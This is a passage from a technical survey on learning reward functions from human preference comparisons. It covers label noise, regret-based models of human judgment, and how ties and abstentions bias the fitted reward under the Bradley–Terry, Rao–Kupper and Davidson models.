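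Label noise matters less when something else already limits the agents' performance. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a separate memoryless reward model for each of 100 simulated users with different tastes. Under ordinary training, B-Pref's simulated label errors lowered the users' average satisfaction from 0.26 to 0.23 across four tasks. With 12 users, the errors made no clear difference, while a better way of training the agents raised satisfaction from 0.25 to 0.38 even with clean labels.

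### Methods that discount bad labels

The simplest way to deal with suspicious labels is to drop them. Pairs with unusually high loss are more likely to have wrong labels, if the predictor learns the general pattern before it memorises the exceptions. Rajaram and colleagues added this filtering to Kim and colleagues' Transformer. They ignored the pairs with the highest loss at each training step, gradually raising the ignored share to 30%.

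Their own method, SARA, sorts the segments from all the pairs into a preferred set and a rejected set, with ties in both, so it doesn't rely on individual comparisons. A Transformer learns a summary of each set that keeps the two summaries far apart. The reward at each step is the similarity between the agent's trajectory so far and the summary of the preferred set. A mislabelled segment in the preferred set has little influence if it doesn't resemble the others.

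The tests used 100 to 500 human comparisons per task, with some of the decisive labels flipped. The human labels already contained an unknown number of errors, so the "0% flipped" data has errors too. The averages below cover four Hopper and Walker tasks and two tasks in which a robot arm works in a kitchen, with eight runs per task. The correlation measures how closely the predicted reward for each step follows the benchmark's own reward.

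| Labels flipped | Score: Transformer | Score: dropping pairs | Score: SARA | Correlation: Transformer | Correlation: dropping pairs | Correlation: SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 77.8 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 78.0 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 77.7 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 70.7 | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.20 |

SARA's score hardly changed with up to 20% of labels flipped, while the plain Transformer's fell by about ten points at 20%. Dropping pairs recovered some of that loss but lowered the score slightly when no errors were added, presumably because it also discarded correct but surprising labels. SARA did better than the plain Transformer in 16 of 24 combinations of task and error rate. The reported p-value of 0.0065 was calculated as if those combinations were independent, although they come from only six tasks.

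The damage is also greater than it looks from the agents' scores. On Walker with partly expert data, flipping 40% of the labels reduced the correlation between the Transformer's predicted reward and the true reward from 0.50 to −0.14, so the predicted reward tended to be slightly higher where the true reward was lower. But the agent's score fell only from 109.7 to 93.7. These agents learned offline from recorded behaviour, much of it good, which limits the harm a bad reward can do. Agents trained on the true reward averaged only 76.2 on the six tasks, so it is hard to tell good rewards apart by their scores on this benchmark.

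Rajaram and colleagues left out the maze tasks because earlier work had found a critical bug in them. In the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers, the Transformer had its largest lead on the maze tasks, so the bug is a reason for caution about those results.

SARA gives up some information in return for its robustness. The less bad of two bad segments goes into the preferred set, and the slightly worse of two excellent ones goes into the rejected set. Rajaram and colleagues accept that ordinary reward models can do better when the labels are good.

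Errors may also be more common on some pairs than others. For example, a fast movement is easier to misjudge than a slow one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair of language-model answers, based on what the pair contains, and builds it into the loss. This is more realistic than a single error rate, but it makes mistakes harder to distinguish from preferences. If people keep giving an unexpected answer about fast movements, they may be misjudging them or they may dislike them, and the labels look the same in both cases.

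Checking the annotators can also catch errors before training. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports noise rates above 20% in many language-model datasets. It models an annotator who answers some questions carefully and flips a coin on the rest, much as Christiano and colleagues did, and proposes monitoring annotators by how consistently they answer repeated questions. If an annotator is careful with probability η and always gives the same answer when careful, they will answer a repeated question the same way with probability (1 + η²)/2, which is 0.905 for η = 0.9 and 0.625 for η = 0.5. Repeating questions can therefore reveal carelessness even when nobody knows the right answers, though not mistakes that a person makes consistently.

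### People judge where a segment starts and ends

When people's choices consistently depart from the preference model, the problem is different, because more labels only make the estimate of the wrong reward more precise. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) questioned the assumption that people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments total −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each equally often, but most people would surely prefer the first.

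Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward that an agent can still expect from state s. If actions have predictable results, the two models are:

| Model | Value of a segment | Probability of preferring the first |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | S = Σ r_t | 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂))) |
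| Regret | G = V*(start) − (S + V*(end)) | 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₂ − G₁))) |

In the example, V* is −5 at the start. After two steps towards the goal it is −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away it is −7, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

If chance affects the outcome, the general formula is

G = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)],

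where Q* is the expected total after taking action a_t and acting optimally from then on. This judges the decision and not the luck. Somebody who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high summed reward, but the purchase still counts as a bad decision.

Knox and colleagues recruited people online to see which model fits real answers, and taught them the rules of a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two per step. Participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. The researchers removed all "can't tell" answers and everyone who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

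The average loss on held-out answers was 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model is clearly better, but neither predicts individual answers well. The regret model typically assigned a probability of 57% to the answer a person gave, and the summed-reward model assigned 54%. Even when the difference in summed reward was held constant, people tended to prefer the path whose end was a greater improvement on its start.

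The difference mattered most when data were scarce. With roughly 18 to 91 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal behaviour, although the regret model usually did slightly better. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those comparisons, that model did worse than random behaviour.

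One objection to regret is that it assumes people can recognise the best decision. Regret still fitted better in the game Knox and colleagues chose, where bad moves are obvious but the best route is hard to work out. However, the participants had learned the exact rewards, while people who judge a robot's gait know neither the numerical reward nor what the best possible gait would be.

### What the predictor learns from regret

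If people judge by regret, it is worth asking what all the predictors that assume summed reward have been learning. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, found a simple answer. Regret is also a sum over steps, so the usual loss fits it without any change. The number that the network learns for each step is no longer the reward, though. It is the optimal advantage,

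A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which is zero for the best action and negative for every other. In the example, a step towards the goal has a true reward of −1 and an advantage of 0. A step away also has a reward of −1, but its advantage is −2.

An agent that treats exact advantages as rewards still learns the best policy. It may learn faster, because the best action in each state has the highest immediate reward and the agent doesn't have to discover long-term consequences. In simulations, agents learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward. This could explain why the summed-reward assumption has worked so well in practice despite its poor fit to human answers.

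Comparisons of equal-length segments don't determine the constant that can be added to every step's reward, and this can cause problems. Suppose 60% of the steps in the training data lead away from the goal. The average advantage is then −1.2, and shifting the rewards to a mean of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, adds 1.2 to every step. A step towards the goal then earns 1.2 and a step away earns −0.8. Each round trip earns 0.4, so the agent can keep collecting reward by going back and forth without reaching the goal. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by keeping episodes the same length.

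Knox and colleagues tested the idea in 1,080 runs on small grids. They compared an agent that maximises the total of the learned values with one that takes the highest-valued action in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, which one did better depended, as predicted, on whether the best loop had a positive or negative total and whether the best policy finished the episode. Training on segments that continue past the end of an episode, with the agent standing still, moved the constant closer to its proper value but didn't fully correct it.

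Advantages also transfer less well than rewards to a changed environment. If somebody blocks the shortest path to the goal, reaching the goal is as valuable as before, but the best action changes in many states. A predictor that learned advantages would still direct the agent towards the blocked path.

### Changing how people answer

The gap between people and the model can also be narrowed by changing how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people answer the way the algorithm assumes, without changing what they value. They used the delivery game again and compared each treated group with a control group.

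| Intervention | Target model | People (treated / control) | Did answers move towards the model? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show each path's summed reward | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show each path's regret | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to add up rewards | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Teach people to work out regret | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
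| Teach rewards, then test in a new game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach regret, then test in a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Ask about "immediate outcomes" | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Ask about "decision-making" | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the numbers worked, but this is impossible on a real task, where the comparisons are needed to learn the reward. Training people is more practical, but it can make the learned reward worse. This happened with people who had learned to add up rewards and did so faithfully, apparently because comparisons based on summed reward do not determine the reward's additive constant.

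Regret training did not carry over to a second game, in which people steered a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that having to work out regret and learn a new game was too tiring. There was also less to gain from training, because untrained people already answered more in line with regret than trained people did with summed reward.

The easiest intervention was to replace "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Both changes had small effects on the answers, and only the effect of the first was statistically significant. In another version of the game, where tunnels carried the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up as well as what it had earned. This question moved answers significantly towards regret,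 which was not the intended target.

These results are preliminary, because each group had nine or ten people and improvements in the learned reward were judged by eye from graphs. They do suggest that the instructions people receive can affect the learned reward. When Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only the events in the clip, they were in effect asking them to compare summed reward. A different instruction might have produced a different reward from the same people.

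### Whether an LSTM should learn these habits

An LSTM can only memorise purely random errors, because they contain no pattern to learn. When errors come from an annotator's consistent habits, an LSTM can represent many habits that a network without memory cannot. None of the experiments with imperfect annotators or regret fitted an LSTM to comparisons, so what follows is reasoning from how the networks work.

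Predicting regret requires no memory if the observation includes everything relevant, because the advantage depends only on the current state and action. It does require memory in the example with the key, where a step along the corridor towards the treasure is the best move if the agent has the key and a mistake if it doesn't. A memoryless predictor could learn only an average of the two cases, whereas an LSTM could reward each step correctly. That would help the agent, but it would also tie the reward to the layout of this building.

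The myopic annotator creates the opposite danger. An LSTM can count steps, so if all training segments have 50 steps, it can learn to give more weight to events near the end. If the weight falls by 10% for each step back from the end, the same event is worth about 175 times as much at step 50 as at step 1. If the LSTM's memory is then reset every 50 steps while the agent learns, the agent has a strong incentive to wait until late in each 50-step window, which the annotator did not want if they simply remembered the end of each clip better.

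A memoryless predictor can't tell how far into a clip an event occurs, so it has to average over the positions where the event appears. If all kinds of event are equally common early and late in the clips, each is discounted by about the same factor, so their relative values stay about the same and the habit acts mostly like noise. Only events that usually come late, such as finishing a task, would look more valuable than they are. Here the simpler network has an advantage because it can't fit the habit.

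The sliding window described earlier offers an LSTM some protection too, because the agent receives only the reward for the last step of each window, where the myopic annotator's weight is always 1. This works if the network assigns reward to the step where the event happens, which the comparisons don't guarantee.

The predictor should therefore learn an annotator's habit only if it reflects what the person wants, and the comparisons alone don't show whether it does. One annotator may prefer clips where the key comes before the treasure, and another may prefer clips that end with the best moment. Training with the loss fits both as preferences about order. To learn more, a designer can show people two clips with the same events in a different order and ask them to explain their choice. If they say the order shouldn't matter, the designer can add that pair to the training data as a tie.

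## What happens to pairs without a preference

Annotators sometimes decline to say which of two segments is better. A designer can drop these pairs, record them as ties or remove the option to decline. Any of these choices can distort the fitted reward, and how badly depends mostly on why people declined.

### Why people decline

| Reason | Example | Bearing on the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear clip | The robot's own arm hides the cup it is holding | None |
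| Near tie | Two robots walk at almost the same speed | The two totals are close |
| Conflicting merits | One traffic-light plan lets more cars through, and the other produces less carbon | Depends on a trade-off that the person hasn't settled |
| Two bad options | Both robots fall over at once | Both totals are low, but one may be lower |
| Fatigue | The person has already judged 45 pairs | None |

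An annotator's answer often doesn't show why they gave no preference. Separate buttons for "tie" and "can't tell", like those Christiano and colleagues used, distinguish most near ties from other pairs without a preference, but annotators may choose "can't tell" because the view is obscured, the trade-off is difficult or they are tired. The delivery game of Knox and colleagues also had four buttons, but its "can't tell" button was for paths that seemed indistinguishable, so those answers could include near ties.

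An experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, which taught people a way of judging paths and then tested them in a new game, provides some evidence on fatigue. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), people who had learned to work out regret rated staying focused 2.4 on average, while those who had learned to add up rewards rated it 1.2. The regret group also felt less able to do the calculation. The groups were small, and 2.4 is still closer to easy than difficult. A tired annotator can also keep answering carelessly, which is worse for the reward than declining because nothing marks the careless answers.

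### What researchers do with these answers

Most researchers keep ties but drop "can't tell" answers, as Christiano and colleagues and both delivery-game studies did. Knox and colleagues mention that one could instead try to extract information from the dropped answers.

These answers were rare in the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. Within each experiment, all groups judged the same pairs.

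| Group | Pairs judged | Pairs kept | "Can't tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught to add up rewards | 500 | 497 | 0.6% |
| Taught to work out regret | 500 | 491 | 1.8% |
| Control group for the teaching | 500 | 473 | 5.4% |
| Asked about "immediate outcomes" | 450 | 437 | 2.9% |
| Asked about "decision-making" | 450 | 442 | 1.8% |
| Control group for the questions | 450 | 434 | 3.6% |

In both experiments, people abstained less often when they had a rule to follow or a more specific question to answer. But each group had only nine or ten members, and each member judged 50 pairs, so one or two hesitant people could account for most of the 27 abstentions in the first control group.

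Excluding whole participants removed far more data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 19 of 49 people from the teaching experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The researchers then gave the same pairs to new participants, which kept the set of pairs intact. Knox and colleagues started with 143 people and kept 50. Each person saw 40 to 50 pairs, but the final dataset has about 36 answers per person. Discarded "can't tell" answers may explain part of the difference.

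Abstention was much more common in a traffic-control study by Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*. Their labeller was a small language model, gpt-4.1-nano, which read descriptions of the traffic at a simulated junction. Its output was 1 or 2 for the preferred segment and 0 for uncertainty or no difference. The researchers dropped every pair labelled 0, which removed 44% of about 20,000 answers per training run. They expect more ties and less consistent labels when goals conflict, but the answers don't show how many of the dropped pairs were real ties, because 0 also covered uncertainty.

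Even so, the remaining 11,200 or so answers were enough to train an ensemble of three memoryless networks to predict a useful reward. The agent trained on that reward outperformed agents trained only to maximise traffic flow or only to minimise emissions. It nearly matched an agent trained on the best of nine hand-weighted combinations of the two, with similar traffic flow and emissions of about 65 grams of carbon dioxide per second instead of 60. Lost answers were also cheap to replace, since a whole run cost 10 to 20 cents, but a person taking four seconds per comparison would have spent almost ten hours on those pairs.

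The way the researchers chose pairs may have raised the abstention rate. They drew 5,120 candidates at a time and sent the labeller the 1,024 on which the three predictors disagreed most. These pairs may be harder to judge than random ones. Dropping a pair also leaves the disagreement unresolved, so the system is likely to choose similar pairs again, and the labeller may abstain on those too.

Anyone who reuses existing software needs to know how it handles ties and abstentions. OpenAI's announcement of RL-Teacher described the web page where people compare clips, but not what training does with these answers. A user can find out by marking a few pairs as ties and a few as abstentions, then looking for those pairs and their labels in the training batches.

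### When dropping pairs biases the reward

Suppose that a share P of people would prefer segment A to segment B if everybody answered. Of those who lean towards A, a share q_A actually answer, and of those who lean towards B, a share q_B do. Among the answers that remain, the share for A is

P′ = P q_A / (P q_A + (1 − P) q_B).

Dividing this by the share for B gives the odds:

P′ / (1 − P′) = [P / (1 − P)] × (q_A / q_B).

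Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds. Dropping the abstentions therefore adds ln(q_A / q_B) to the fitted gap.

If abstention depends only on the pair, the two response rates are equal and the added term is zero. For instance, an object that blocks the camera may stop half of all annotators from answering, whichever segment they would have preferred. This halves the number of labels for the pair but doesn't change the expected share that favour A. Fatigue doesn't bias the labels either if people see the pairs in random order, as they did in the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. If people label pairs while the agent is learning, however, those who tire towards the end will mostly decline pairs that show its later behaviour.

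The problem is more serious when abstention depends on which option a person prefers. Suppose that 60 of 100 people prefer a fast gait, A, and 40 prefer a slow one, B. Those who prefer A worry that the robot might fall, so only half of them state a preference, while 90% of those who prefer B do.

| | Lean towards A | Lean towards B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 30 | 36 | 66 |
| Abstain | 30 | 4 | 34 |
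| Everybody | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Once the abstentions are dropped, only 30 of the 66 remaining answers, or 45%, favour A. The gap should be ln(60/40) = 0.41, but the predictor fits ln(30/36) = −0.18, so the agent learns to walk slowly, against the majority's preference. Random flips could reverse a majority only if they affected more than half of the labels. More data won't help, because another thousand people with the same habits would produce the same 45%.

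The bias from dropping abstentions can't be detected from the predictor's loss. If the same response rates apply whenever people compare a fast segment with a slow one, dropping the abstentions acts as a fixed penalty of 0.59 on every fast segment. A reward function can represent that penalty exactly, so the learned reward will fit the remaining answers as well as the correct reward would have fitted a full set, and it will also predict held-out answers well.

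The abstention rate limits how large the error can be. The share for A is lowest if everyone who abstained leans towards B, and highest if they all lean towards A.

| Abstentions | Share for A among the answers | Possible share among everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 60% | 57% to 62% |
| 34% | 45% | 30% to 64% |
| 44% | 60% | 34% to 78% |

Abstentions could overturn a 60% majority at the 44% rate in the traffic study, but not at 5.4%, the highest rate in the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. These limits apply to averages over many answers, so they are useful for groups of similar pairs but not for a single pair with one label.

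Near ties cause a milder bias. Suppose that people perceive the true gap plus a random error, distributed as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and abstain whenever the perceived difference is less than 1. If the true gap is 1, 73% lean towards the better segment and 27% towards the worse one. Most of those who lean the wrong way do so only weakly, so 44% of them answer, compared with 68% of those who lean the right way. The fitted gap is therefore 1.43 instead of 1. A true gap of 4 becomes 4.96, so small gaps grow by a larger proportion than big ones. The order of the segments doesn't change, and an even split stays even.

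A designer can introduce a much stronger bias by screening people on their answers. Knox and colleagues removed 35 of the 85 people who had passed a test of the rules, for preferring at least once a path that hit a sheep to one that did not. Every remaining answer on such pairs was therefore against hitting the sheep, whatever the original split. This was reasonable in their game, because everyone had learned that hitting a sheep cost $50. On a task with no known reward, the same kind of screening would make the designer's opinion look unanimous.

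### Where dropped pairs leave gaps

Even when abstention doesn't bias the answers, it can remove nearly all comparisons of a certain kind. The simulated annotators of Lee and colleagues include one that skips a pair if even the better segment earns too little:

max(R₁, R₂) < δ_skip,

where R₁ and R₂ are the true rewards of the two segments, added up over their steps. Another calls a pair a tie if |R₁ − R₂| is less than a threshold δ_equal, and gives it the label (0.5, 0.5), as *RIME* (2024) explains.

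Kim and Choi applied both rules to the simulated users in their 2026 experiments. They set each threshold at 10% of a user's average segment return and checked the skip rule first. With an average return of 5, both thresholds are 0.5, which gives these results:

| Return of first segment | Return of second segment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | Skipped |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Tie |
| 5.0 | 5.3 | Tie |
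| 0.4 | 1.5 | Second preferred, apart from random mistakes |

The difference is 0.3 in each of the first three rows, but the simulated user skips the pair only when both returns are low. The tie threshold is also unrealistically sharp. In this example, a user always declares a tie when the returns differ by 0.49, but picks the better segment 99.8% of the time when they differ by 0.51, before random mistakes are added. Kim and Choi combined these rules with three other kinds of imperfection, so the small drop in satisfaction they measured doesn't show the effect of skipping alone.

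The skip rule matters most at the start of training, when the agent rarely does anything well. If 1% of segments reach the threshold, both segments fall below it in 98% of random pairs, and the annotator skips those pairs. The annotator skips 81% of pairs if 10% of segments reach the threshold, and 25% if half of them do.

Poor segments still appear in comparisons with good ones, but those comparisons provide little information about which of two poor segments is worse. Suppose that a clip of a robot kneeling is worth 0.5 more than one of it lying on its back, and a clip of it walking is worth 4 more than kneeling. Direct comparisons between kneeling and lying measure the difference fairly efficiently, because 62% of people prefer kneeling and 38% prefer lying. If people skip that pair, the predictor has to infer the difference from how often each loses to walking. Kneeling loses 98.2% of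 the time and lying 98.9%, so estimating the difference to the same precision takes about 70 times as many labels. With an oracle that never makes mistakes, walking would always win, so even unlimited comparisons with walking would not reveal the difference.

The predictor can therefore give lying a higher reward than kneeling. This may never affect an agent that can already walk, but one that cannot yet walk could learn to lie still when kneeling would have been a step towards getting up.

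Skipping pairs could also hide faults in an LSTM's memory. Early and colleagues found that their predictor gradually began to score an agent waiting at the treasure as if it had the key. Suppose that this fault gives a long wait without the key a score of 10 when it should be 0. If that clip is compared with a successful clip that scores 60, the successful clip still leads by 50, so the loss and its gradient are almost zero. If it is compared with a clip of the agent wandering elsewhere without the key, the gap is 10 when it should be 0, and a tie label would give a gradient of almost 0.5 and push the false reward down strongly. But both of those clips are worthless, so the skip rule removes the pair that could have corrected the fault. This argument follows from the loss and has no direct experimental support, since Early and colleagues trained on returns and had no pairs to skip.

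Dropping pairs with conflicting merits leaves a different gap, because the remaining labels don't show how to weigh one merit against another. Suppose the reward for traffic control is w₁ times the number of cars that get through minus w₂ times the carbon they emit. If the labeller answers only when one segment is better on both counts, every answer is consistent with any positive w₁ and w₂. Thousands of such labels would not show how much extra carbon is acceptable to get one more car through, which is the main thing the designer needs to learn.

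The labeller in the traffic study did resolve at least some conflicts. In a second experiment, north–south and east–west traffic competed for green lights, and the researchers varied the instructions. The north–south share was close to half with no priority, 58% when the instructions mentioned buses in that direction, and 77% when they mentioned possible emergency vehicles. The answers left after the researchers dropped the uncertain ones must therefore have carried some information about the trade-off.

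### Recording an abstention as a tie

Labeling a pair (0.5, 0.5) keeps it in the training data. The label suits a real tie, but if a clip is unclear, the true gap between the two clips could be any size.

Suppose that a share m of answers to a pair are abstentions of this kind and the designer records them all as ties. The predictor then fits the probability

P′ = (1 − m)P + m/2.

For a true gap of 2, P is 0.881. If 30% of the answers are abstentions, P′ is 0.7 × 0.881 + 0.15 = 0.767, and the fitted gap is 1.19. If those answers were dropped instead, the fitted gap would still be 2.

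| True gap | 5.4% recorded as ties | 30% recorded as ties | 44% recorded as ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 1.64 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 3.57 | 1.73 | 1.26 |

Random flips cause the same compression. Recording 30% of answers as ties has the same average effect as flipping 15% of them, so the largest gaps again shrink the most. The effect on a single pair is milder, however, because a network that memorises a false tie learns to score the two segments equally instead of scoring the worse one higher.

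Half-labels don't remove the bias that arises when people who lean one way abstain more often, either. In the example with the two gaits, 30 people choose the fast one, 36 choose the slow one and 34 abstain. Splitting the abstentions equally gives the fast gait 47% of the votes. That is closer to the true 60% than the 45% obtained by dropping the abstentions, but it still puts the slow gait ahead.

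If m is known and the same for every pair, replacing P in the loss with (1 − m)P + m/2 undoes the compression. Christiano and colleagues used this formula with m = 0.1 to allow for random answers. With abstentions, though, the designer already knows which answers carry no preference and can leave them out. The correction is more useful for old datasets in which abstentions and ties are already merged.

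Even real ties can lower performance if the model assigns them no probability. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoided this loss in translation and summarization by giving ties a probability of their own.

### Forcing a choice

A designer can also remove the "tie" and "can't tell" options and accept only "left" or "right". How well this works depends on whether people who would have abstained have a preference to express.

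Forcing people to choose often corrects the errors caused by dropping near ties. In the earlier example, people abstained if they perceived a difference of less than 1, and dropping their answers raised the fitted gap from 1 to 1.43. If everyone has to follow their slight preference, the fitted gap returns to 1. A forced choice also restores the 60% majority for the fast gait, provided that the hesitant people answer according to their leaning, and it supplies the missing comparisons between two bad segments, so the predictor can learn that kneeling is better than lying down.

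If the clip is unclear, people can only guess. When 30% of answers to a pair with a true gap of 2 are guesses, the fitted gap is 1.19, the same as if the designer had recorded those guesses as ties. But guesses do more harm than ties when each pair has only one label, because half of the guesses name the wrong segment and the designer can't distinguish guesses from considered answers.

Pairs with conflicting merits are harder to deal with. A forced answer may reveal how a person weighs traffic against carbon, and dropping the pair would lose that information. But a person with no settled view may judge by traffic simply because a long queue of cars is easier to see than emissions. If many people do this, the predictor will learn to undervalue emissions, and the forced answers will look like clear evidence for that lower value.

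Follow-up questions avoid some of these problems. After someone presses "can't tell", the interface can ask why, and which segment they would choose if they had to. The designer can then leave out guesses about unclear clips, use slight preferences between near ties, and examine trade-offs separately. This takes extra time, but only on pairs that people would otherwise have declined to judge.

### What to record and check

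The system should store every pair it shows, including those without a usable answer, along with the original answer, the annotator, the time taken, the position in the session and the side on which each clip appeared. It should also save the score gap predicted when it chose the pair, because later training will change that prediction. With these records, a designer can break down the abstention rate in three ways.

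**By annotator.** If the 27 abstentions in the control group were spread across ten people, that would suggest a few difficult pairs, but if 20 came from one person, that would suggest a personal habit. Giving some of that person's declined pairs to other people can help show whether the pairs or the habit is responsible. Comparing the choices of people who abstain often with those of people who rarely do can also help. If the two groups judge similar pairs but favour different behaviour, abstention may depend on which behaviour a person prefers, although the difference in taste may be unrelated to abstention.

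It helps to calculate the abstention rate separately for different types of pair, such as two failures, two successes, one of each, fast against slow movement, and clips with or without an important object in view. With an overall rate of 10%, people could still be declining 80% of the pairs with two failures and almost none of the others. With an LSTM, the designer should also separate clips that show an important earlier event from clips that start after it. If people often decline because they can't tell whether the agent already has a key, for example, showing the earlier steps may be better than collecting more answers to the same short clips.

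If people abstain because the two clips are nearly tied, abstentions should be most common where the predicted reward gap is close to zero and become rarer as the gap grows in either direction. A rate that stays at, say, 20% whatever the gap suggests unclear video or fatigue. Frequent abstentions at large gaps suggest that the predictor is overconfident, or that it predicts a clear difference where people see an unresolved trade-off. The predicted gap is only a rough guide, because the predictor was trained on the pairs that people did answer and may be least accurate on the kinds they avoid.

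These breakdowns can show where to look, but not which way the people who abstained were leaning. To find that out, the designer has to ask some of them again, with a longer clip or a forced choice. In the example with the two gaits, 30 of the 34 people who abstained lean towards the fast one. Suppose the designer of a larger study with the same proportions asks 50 of the people who abstained to choose. If 44 of them pick the fast gait, the estimated share for everybody is 0.30 + 0.34 × 0.88 = 0.60. The sampling error from the 50 extra answers is only about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to show that the majority in the original data was wrong.

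## Models that treat ties and incomparability as answers

Dropping undecided answers, splitting them into half-labels and forcing a choice all keep the Bradley–Terry model, which allows only two answers. The alternative is to change the formula to give each button in the interface its own probability. The loss for a pair is then the negative natural log of the probability of the button the annotator pressed.

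### Two formulas for ties

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed one such formula in 1967. They reasoned that a judge's senses may be too blunt to detect a small difference, as Chen and colleagues explain, so the judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is below a threshold. If the threshold is ln θ and the score gap is Δ, the probabilities are:

P(first) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(−Δ))

P(second) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(Δ))

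P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(first) × P(second)

When θ = 1, there are no ties and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The earlier example, in which people abstain when they perceive a difference of less than 1, used this model with θ = e ≈ 2.72.

Roger Davidson started from a different idea in 1970. He required the odds between the two decisive answers to stay the same whether or not people may also declare a tie, and he made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the other two. This gives:

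P(first) = exp(Δ/2) / D

P(second) = exp(−Δ/2) / D

P(tie) = ν / D

where D = exp(Δ/2) + exp(−Δ/2) + ν. A larger ν means more ties, and ν = 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model.

Dropping the ties affects the fitted reward differently under the two formulas. Under Davidson's model, P(first) divided by P(second) is exp(Δ), as it is without ties, so the remaining answers still follow the Bradley–Terry model. Dropping the ties therefore wastes labels but doesn't bias the fitted gap.

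Under the Rao–Kupper model, the fitted gap after dropping the ties is

Δ + ln[(1 + θ exp(Δ)) / (θ + exp(Δ))].

For small gaps, this multiplies the true gap by 2θ/(θ + 1), which is 4/3 for θ = 2 and 3/2 for θ = 3. For large gaps, it adds almost ln θ. In the earlier example, where a fall loses 4 points and a good step gains 0.5, θ = 3 gives fitted values of 5.05 and 0.75, so seven good steps instead of eight make up for a fall.

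Recording ties as (0.5, 0.5) instead shrinks the learned reward gaps. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculated the shrinkage under the Rao–Kupper model when annotators have no tie button and pick at random when they would have used it. Half-labels have the same effect on average, so the result applies to them too. Small gaps are multiplied by 4θ/(θ + 1)², and large ones lose up to ln[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)]. A set of statistics slides, *Extended Bradley-Terry models* (2010), calls counting ties as half-wins a crude approximation.

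The next table compares the two models at θ = 3 and ν = 2. With these values, two equally good segments tie half the time under either model.

| True gap | Rao–Kupper: ties | Gap if dropped | Gap if half-labels | Davidson: ties | Gap if dropped | Gap if half-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 1.47 | 0.77 | 47% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 2.80 | 1.61 | 39% | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5% | 5.05 | 3.51 | 21% | 4 | 2 |
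| 8 | 0.1% | 9.10 | 7.49 | 4% | 8 | 4 |

In the Davidson columns, where ν = 2, half-labels cut every gap exactly in half. Halving them is harmless because the designer rescales the reward before the agent receives it. At other values of ν, the gaps don't all shrink by the same factor.

If many annotators have judged the same few pairs, a designer can find out which model suits them before fitting any reward. Under the Rao–Kupper model, the share of ties divided by the product of the two segments' shares of the votes is θ² − 1 for every pair. Under Davidson's model, the square of the tie share divided by the same product is ν² for every pair. Suppose that one pair gets 25% for each segment and 50% ties, and another gets 71.1% for the first segment, 4.3% for the second and 24.6% ties. The first ratio is about 8 for both pairs, while the second falls from 4 to about 2, so the Rao–Kupper model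 suits these annotators.

Both models pull the gap of a tied pair towards zero, as half-labels do, but with different strength. The gradient is P(first) − P(second) for Rao–Kupper and half of that for Davidson. If the predicted gap is 4 and the annotator marks a tie, the gradient is 0.94 under Rao–Kupper, 0.38 under Davidson and 0.48 with a half-label. An unexpected tie therefore pulls about twice as strongly under Rao–Kupper as with a half-label, which is a drawback if the annotator pressed the tie button because the clip was unclear.

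### Tie models in language-model training

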